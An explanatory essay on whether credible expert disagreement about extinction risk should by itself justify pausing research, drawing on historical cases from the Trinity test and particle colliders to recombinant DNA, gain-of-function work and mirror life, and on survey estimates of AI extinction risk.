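# Should Expert Disagreement About Extinction Risk Be Enough to Pause Research?

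## What does it mean to pause research because experts disagree?

Some scientific research may risk causing human extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology, high-energy particle accelerators and badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes. Experts often give very different estimates of such risks. One proposed response, called the disagreement standard here, treats credible disagreement among qualified experts about the chance of human extinction as enough by itself to pause the research. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to end after a set time or when a stated condition is met. The standard is related to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before science has established a harm.

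The most important word in the question is "enough", because philosophers distinguish necessary conditions from sufficient ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life but do not make a person on their own. A sufficient condition guarantees the result, whatever else is true. By the traditional definition, being born within the sound of London's Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

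Under the disagreement standard, expert disagreement is enough to justify a pause, regardless of how large the benefits are, how high the risk estimates are, or what rival laboratories will do in the meantime. But disagreement is not necessary to justify one. If every expert put the chance of extinction at 30%, there would be an excellent reason to stop.

A much weaker view is that disagreement is relevant to the decision. Someone can treat it as a reason to get a second review, run the experiment at a smaller scale, or weigh it against the benefits, and still deny that it settles whether to stop. People can also be concerned about extinction without supporting a pause. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that reducing that risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a pause.

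Not every argument for a halt rests on disagreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI far smarter than humans, potentially for decades. Its introduction mentions that experts differ, then cites the view of many of them that the chance of extinction from AI is around 10%, and raises the question of how governments should respond even if it is "only" that. This argument rests on the size of the risk, since a 10% risk would be just as alarming if all the experts agreed on it. An argument for pausing because experts disagree would have to rest on the spread of their opinions.

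### Four blanks to fill in

Nobody could apply the standard as worded above. It leaves open whose opinions count, how much experts must disagree, which research must stop, and what would allow it to resume.

The officials who would order a pause are seldom experts themselves, so they face what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/expert problem of how an outsider can tell who the experts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists Goldman's five kinds of evidence an outsider can use: the arguments each side offers, how many other apparent experts agree, credentials and other appraisals of competence, interests and biases, and track records. Track records don't help with extinction, because nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly. Interests are hard to weigh, because the people who know a new technology best are often the people building it.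 Officials who count a wide range of people as experts will almost certainly find disagreement, but they may find none if they count only the team running the experiment.

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they are equally likely to judge a question correctly. True peers are rare. One encyclopedia entry compares this to body weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but someone who cannot tell which of two people is heavier will decide much as if they did. Similarly, a government with no good grounds for ranking its advisers will decide much as if they were peers.

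A standard that pauses research when experts disagree has to specify how far apart they must be. In the broadest sense, any difference in confidence is a disagreement, so an expert who puts the risk at 1% disagrees with one who puts it at 1.1%. Counting such differences would stop nearly all research, so the word "credible" has to narrow the standard. The distance between estimates is a poor test on its own. Estimates of one in a billion and one in a million differ by a factor of a thousand, yet both experts might happily proceed, while perhaps neither would if their estimates were 4% and 6%. A more sensible test would require at least one qualified expert, or some share of the field, to put the risk above a stated level, but that test would depend on the size of the risk as well as on disagreement.

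The disagreement is also about a probability, not about what to do. Two experts who both put the chance of extinction at 2% may still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one of them expects more from the research. When experts are split, a person can suspend judgement about the chance of extinction, but suspending the research is a less modest step because it is a choice about what to do. The encyclopedia entry describes a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgement on which is better, but if she deliberates for days she has in effect chosen not to operate. Similarly, an experiment doesn't happen while people are undecided about running it, but existing work continues while they are undecided about imposing a pause. Suspending judgement therefore favours whatever happens by default, and somebody still has to argue for that default.

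A pause can stop one experiment, a method or a whole field. The U.S. Senate's *AI Data Center Moratorium* bill reproduces a 2023 open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time. Other proposals limit the computing power used to train a system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a limit would not pause AI development, even if it were below the amounts now in common use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems. Some measures described as pauses would only slow development.

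The 2023 letter called for a halt of at least six months. A halt could instead last until a condition is met. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens a restriction when somebody meets it, and "termination condition" for the special case that ends the restriction for good. Expert agreement is one possible condition, and Finke leaves open which question the experts would have to agree on. Governments might ask them how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years, or only whether researchers had solved certain technical problems.

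A pause can also end on conditions unrelated to expert opinion. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and review processes in place. Experts could still be as divided when that pause ended as when it began. The bill also contains a separate, permanent ban on superintelligence. It was unlikely to pass when its sponsors unveiled it, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

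### Disagreement as a trigger, consensus as an exit

The disagreement standard is a rule for starting a pause. It is often paired with a consensus standard for ending one, under which research stays prohibited until experts broadly agree that it is safe. The two standards lead to different decisions in several situations.

| State of expert opinion | Disagreement standard | Consensus standard |
|---|---|---|
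| Nobody has assessed the work | No pause | Prohibited |
| All experts agree on a 5% chance of extinction | No pause on this ground | Prohibited |
| Experts split between a negligible chance and a serious one | Pause | Prohibited |
| Nearly all call the work safe; a few qualified experts dissent | Pause | Permitted |

The consensus standard is stricter than a rule of pausing when experts disagree if nobody has studied the work or everyone agrees it is dangerous. It can be more lenient if only a few experts dissent, because a broad consensus need not be unanimous.

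If disagreement is always enough to stop research, then research can proceed only where experts agree. A pause that governments renew for as long as experts disagree will end when they reach a consensus that the research is safe, much as a prohibition under the consensus standard would. (Experts might instead come to agree that the research is dangerous, which would end the disagreement without giving a reason to proceed.) Someone who wants a single six-month pause, followed by a restart whatever experts then think, holds a weaker view than either rule, namely that disagreement is enough to justify a temporary delay.

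The best-known current proposal of this type is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Bloomberg covered it on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's own release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute counts 71,390 signatures,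 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Under the Statement, the prohibition is "not lifted before" the two conditions hold, so both are necessary. This is more demanding than the consensus standard alone, because the ban would stay in place if the public objected, even with a perfect scientific consensus. The Statement also does not require the ban to end once both conditions hold. Expert disagreement is not the stated reason for the ban. The preamble lists worries that range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and human extinction, and a person could sign because of any of them. In practice, the Statement has the same effect as the disagreement standard for as long as experts remain split over whether superintelligence would be safe.

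Russell, in the same release, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. It is still a pause as the word is used here, a halt with a condition for lifting it. But Russell's description does show that the burden of persuasion falls on those who want to build superintelligence. Under the Statement, they must win over the scientific community, and anyone who wants to prevent it need only point out that this has not happened.

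### What the experts' numbers mean

An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 2% is stating a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The figure cannot be a frequency, because nobody has a sample of worlds in which people tried the experiment. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes the relevant probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence now available. A cave is unsafe in this sense if a traveller cannot tell whether it houses a hungry lion, even if it turns out to be empty. Bostrom's earlier paper gives the example of the first atomic explosion, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the risk was real for people deciding with the knowledge they had then.

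The usual way to turn such probabilities into a decision is to compute an expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A bet with a one-in-four chance of winning 10 and a three-in-four chance of losing 2 has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1. Declining is worth 0, so the bet has the higher expected value. Most people are content to reason this way about small bets they can repeat.

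Extinction, unlike the loss of an ordinary bet, cannot be reversed. A government can reopen a laboratory that it closed by mistake, but nothing comparable is possible for an extinct species. Unlike ordinary disasters, extinction also leaves nobody to learn from it. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents largely by suffering them and then changing their habits, but Bostrom stressed in a 2002 paper that trial and error cannot work when nobody survives the first error. This also means that people cannot safely use the most natural way of finding out which experts were right, which is to wait and see whether the catastrophe happens.

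The other difference is that extinction prevents all later lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills 100%. Parfit saw a larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the 99% war, because only the 100% war destroys all of future history, though he thought most people would disagree. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

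Such figures depend on Bostrom's explicit assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Many moral philosophers reject the last assumption. Someone who counts only people alive today will calculate a far smaller loss, even though everyone still dies.

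On a hypothetical panel, ten equally qualified experts have examined a piece of research and estimated the chance that it causes human extinction.

| Number of experts | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 1 | 30% |

Pausing the research is worth 0. Going ahead is worth +1 if it succeeds and −99 if it ends in catastrophe. The units are arbitrary, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's count of future lives would make the loss larger than 99.

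These ten people disagree by almost any definition, but whether their disagreement triggers a pause depends on how high an estimate of the risk must be to count and how many experts must hold it. The work would stop if the rule required one qualified expert to put the risk above 10%, but not if it required a majority to put it above 1%. The consensus standard is also hard to apply, because six of the ten agree on exactly a one in a thousand chance that everybody dies, and it is not obvious that any of the six would call that safe.

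## What was decided in earlier cases where research might have endangered everyone?

Scientists have several times had to decide whether to continue work that some of them feared could do catastrophic harm. In the main physics cases, they calculated the danger and went ahead. In biology, where nobody could calculate it confidently, they have more often paused the work.

### The first atomic bomb

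In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer's colleagues wondered whether an atomic bomb, which would be hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, could start fusion that would spread through the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the concern to Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the American bomb project. The magazine Nautilus retells their meeting from Compton's later account.

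Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. In 1946, a year after the test, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the comparison for air. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and wanted further work. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first explosion, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew.

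The best-known figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. By Buck's account, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

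Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in a 1976 letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He also said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, which misreports the figure as one in three million.

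The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports a different explanation. Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton made it up "off the top of his head". Kent agrees that the physics could not have produced such a number. But Compton lived for three years after the interview and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected the figure, so Kent infers that Compton did say it and would have accepted a real risk of about that size. This seems the most likely reading. The figure is some evidence of how much risk one leader would have tolerated in wartime, but not of how dangerous the test was.

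A small number of scientists and officials decided the matter in secret. The public learned of it only years later.

Not every physicist was satisfied even after the test. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, warned that an underwater explosion planned for that summer might ignite the sea, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, called the general concern about air and water "very well taken" and set out to examine it in detail. The Navy went ahead with the explosion in July. Under the disagreement standard, officials would first have had to decide whether Bridgman, an eminent physicist from a related field, was a qualified expert.

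Later work supported Bethe. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real oceans contain.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) traces the alarm to an exchange between Walter Wagner, a member of the public, and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Wagner asked whether the machine was certain to be too weak to make a miniature black hole. Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible, but raised a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that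 the collisions might make strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter rich in strange quarks. He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, notes that the strangelet scare seems to have started with this attempt to reassure people.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They reasoned that a strangelet could threaten the Earth only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to come to rest, a collision produced such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge, so that it pulled in ordinary nuclei and grew. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), they judged each condition unlikely and the disaster "firmly excluded", and saw no reason to delay the machine.

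They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include fast-moving nuclei from space, have struck the Moon for about five billion years. In that time, iron nuclei have hit iron on its surface roughly 10²⁸ times with at least as much energy per nucleon as in Brookhaven's older accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

Most of those lunar collisions had roughly the energy of the older machine, well below RHIC's. Cosmic rays also strike a stationary target, so anything they create keeps moving fast and will probably break up in the lunar soil, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could produce a strangelet almost at rest. The committee therefore worked through four cases, each giving an upper bound on the chance of a dangerous strangelet over the collider's ten-year life. The first version of its report gave numbers of strangelets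 rather than probabilities, so the bounds in the middle column follow Kent's conversion. The exception is the last row, where fewer than one strangelet would be expected on the Moon.

| Lunar collisions used for comparison | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older machine's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, older machine's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
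| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | No limit | No limit |

The last row is closest to RHIC's actual conditions, but in that case the Moon's survival does not show that the collisions would be safe. The committee relied most on the first row because theory suggested that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was a fair substitute for gold.

In the first version, the committee wrote that the second and third cases left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody would reassure the public with a one-in-10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. The committee then removed the phrase and said it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. It also conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", but it still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient.

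Kent later guessed at the source of the mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least ten thousand dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, they should have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival rules out a nearly certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a one in 10,000 chance.

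At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid the problem of fast-moving strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets made in these collisions would be slow enough to survive and end up inside newly forming stars. A strangelet that could destroy a planet could also destroy a star, and the star's destruction would resemble a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a slow strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. For a collider producing 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, the total chance of making one would be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

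Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but this does not follow from their bound. If the true risk were as high as the bound, a run of that length would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one. The final Brookhaven report also identified a gap in their argument: a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) identified further gaps, none of which weakened the theoretical case that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

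### Kent's stricter limit

Kent's main complaint was that physicists had called these bounds reassuring without considering how many people were at risk. Multiplying the CERN bound by the world's population gives the largest expected number of deaths that the bound allows:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The weakest numerical bound in the final Brookhaven report, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000 expected deaths in a population of six billion. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows 120. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. Kent replied with two ordinary principles of risk analysis, that people are usually averse to risk and that the loss of many lives is at least as bad as the same number of single deaths added together. If both hold, a 2 × 10⁻⁸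 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

To find a limit, Kent turned to British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million per year. An accident of the kind covered might kill about five people. Applying the same expected loss to six billion people gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Kent then included future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number of people alive now. Including them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. The CERN bound, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, two million times higher than even the looser of Kent's limits.

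These limits do not depend on what the research might achieve. Kent agreed that this criticism was partly fair, since a discovery at RHIC might have a tiny chance of saving many lives. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with the risk of an asteroid causing human extinction, which Kent put at roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year. Kent answered that an unavoidable natural danger does not normally excuse imposing an avoidable one on other people.

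A bound on the risk is also different from an estimate of it. Kent stressed that the true risk would be exactly zero if current theory was right. The physicists disagreed mainly about how much proof they needed, and only slightly, if at all, about how likely the disaster was. A rule triggered by widely differing probability estimates could easily fail to cover a dispute of this kind.

The laboratory and the US government let the experiments proceed, and RHIC began operating in 2000. Kent understood that the government had based its approval partly on the first version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. For future projects, Kent wanted acceptable limits on risk to be agreed well in advance, with input from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

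### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), raised the same questions. Dar and colleagues had already calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for its heavy-ion collisions, which would increase a ten-year bound on the risk from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to roughly one in a thousand. They advised finding better limits or relying more on theory.

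According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory also undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's assurance that current accelerators could not make black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at very short distances, perhaps strong enough for the LHC to produce tiny black holes.

CERN commissioned a safety study, published in 2003, and then an update. In the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun. A difference in speed again weakened the comparison, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside it.

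The reviewers expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody had observed. If black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped billions of them without harm. For black holes that were both stable and neutral, the review relied on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. White dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, would stop even neutral black holes. If these black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have consumed white dwarfs even faster, but astronomers observe white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

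This argument is better than the lunar one because each step assumes the previous one has failed. Ellis and colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Kent had wanted a disinterested panel, but four of the five in this group worked at CERN, including Mangano. Opponents failed to stop the machine in court, and it has since run for years without any sign of a black hole.

### Recombinant DNA

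Biologists in the early 1970s had no comparable calculation. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had combined other DNA with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and persuaded him to stop.

*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how scientists at a 1973 conference wrote to the US National Academies, saying that no hazard had been established but that it would be prudent to examine the possibility seriously. In 1974 Berg and others asked researchers everywhere to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until an international conference could meet. Berg acknowledged that this would delay or even end some worthwhile work. Biologists disagreed about whether the moratorium was necessary,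 but as far as anyone knows they all kept to it.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. In three days the participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. They continued to rule out some experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into conditions for funding. The NIH gradually relaxed many of these conditions as evidence accumulated that the work was mostly safe.

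Of the older cases, this case is the closest to a pause made because of uncertainty, and nobody estimated the probability of the danger. Berg recalled in 2015 that the committee's members privately thought there was "probably" little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". According to AI Impacts, he said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had no data at the time, and that "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach".

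The prudent approach required little sacrifice because the moratorium covered only some experiments and was meant to last only until a scheduled conference. Scientists were also deciding about their own work. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists at Asilomar, a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and notes that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Critics have asked whether the biologists were partly trying to head off stricter rules from outside. People at the time also mostly feared new diseases, which are a smaller danger than extinction.

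### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the disputed kind makes viruses more infectious or more deadly. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed between humans. Supporters said the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early, while critics feared an accident or misuse.

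In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. They ended it when they judged that they had explained the benefits of their research and that several governments had settled their safety rules, although many critics still objected.

Experts on both sides estimated this risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with an estimate of less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mainly because Fouchier assumed that the precautions in his own laboratory reduced the risk far more. The danger, unlike that of igniting the atmosphere, depended on how often people make mistakes and how well equipment works,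 which can't be calculated from physical law.

In October 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily. Some projects received exemptions. In December 2017, the government ended the funding pause and introduced a review process for proposals involving potential pandemic viruses, which allowed it to make decisions even though experts still disagreed.

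President Trump imposed another halt by executive order in May 2025. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. NIH then told dozens of projects to stop, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that the halt included routine work. The deadline passed in September 2025 without the new policy. A pause that lasts until a government writes a new policy can outlast its intended term even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

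### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one, which they thought was at least a decade away.

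A group of scientists warned that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the group had hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

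This recommendation resembles the consensus standard more than the disagreement standard. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, and it came from a large group of experts who agreed about the danger.

The main disagreement is over how much other work to restrict. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group did not want to stop that work. Some chemists and biologists have argued against broad limits on research that is still far from producing an organism. They include Ting Zhu in China, whose laboratory builds mirror-image versions of the cell's machinery. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, because it would be a valuable tool for making drugs and also a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists who agree about mirror cells can therefore still disagree about which earlier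 experiments to allow.

### Who could make a pause hold

The physicists did not pause their work while they disputed the risks, and in the end they did not need to. They understood the relevant forces well enough to show that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that a dangerous black hole was at least very hard to reconcile with the continued existence of stars. The biologists could not rule out danger in this way, and their pauses held because few people could have broken them. In 1974 only a small community could do the work, and most of its members knew one another. In 2014 most of the affected American laboratories depended on the same funder.

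Calls for a pause can fail even in a small research community. Since about 2006, some researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have objected to colleagues sending powerful radio messages into space, because hostile listeners might receive them. Critics asked for a halt and a wider discussion. An international committee drafted principles in 2007 that would have left the decision to transmit to a broadly representative body, but it never adopted them, and people continued to transmit. No funder or regulator controlled the transmitters, and those who wanted to send messages saw no reason to wait.

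Humanity's survival is very weak evidence that these decisions were safe. If the first atomic test had carried a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, humanity would still have survived it with a probability of 99.9997%, almost the same as if the test had been perfectly safe. Survival is also unreliable evidence when nobody would have been left to observe the alternative. For this reason, AI Impacts doubts the argument that cosmic rays would already have destroyed the universe if colliders could. Old white dwarfs are better evidence, since people could have noticed if many of them were missing.

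The same reasoning applies to decisions to stop research. Recombinant DNA turned out to be mostly harmless, but Berg's committee could not have known that in 1974, so a short pause on a few experiments may still have been reasonable.

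## How far apart are experts on extinction from AI, and why?

Thousands of people have given numerical estimates of the danger from AI, which never happened with strangelets or recombinant DNA. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty. But few surveys ask about extinction alone, and the lesser disasters that the others include differ from one survey to the next.

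### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each person saw only some of the questions, and the one on extinction had three randomly assigned wordings.

| What might happen | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
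| AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If permanent disempowerment counts as well as extinction, a rule that paused research when most experts put the risk above 1% would therefore have covered AI in 2023. So would a rule that required only one expert to put the risk above 10%.

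Answers to the different wordings were also inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the median answer was twice as high among people asked about losing control. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. If a small change of wording can double the median, no rule should depend on whether it is 5% or 10%.

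Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered $50 so that people without strong views on AI risk would also reply. They found no sign of a large bias, but the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

High estimates of the risk did not lead most respondents to favor slower progress. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. About two-thirds thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

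### Superforecasters and newer panels

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill in a tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge after talking to each other and competing in teams for prizes, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not.

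According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Individual forecasts were much further apart. For extinction from AI alone, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It made separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and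 physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers. They cover extinction but also disasters that 85% of humanity would survive, so the same experts' figures for extinction alone should be lower, perhaps much lower.

Experts may disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Suppose the two rows covered the only possible worlds, and two people both accepted the panel's figures for 2100. Someone 90% sure of slow progress would put the overall risk at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, while someone 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at 9.2%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of about three even though they agreed on how dangerous each kind of AI is. That difference is still much smaller than the range in the tournament.

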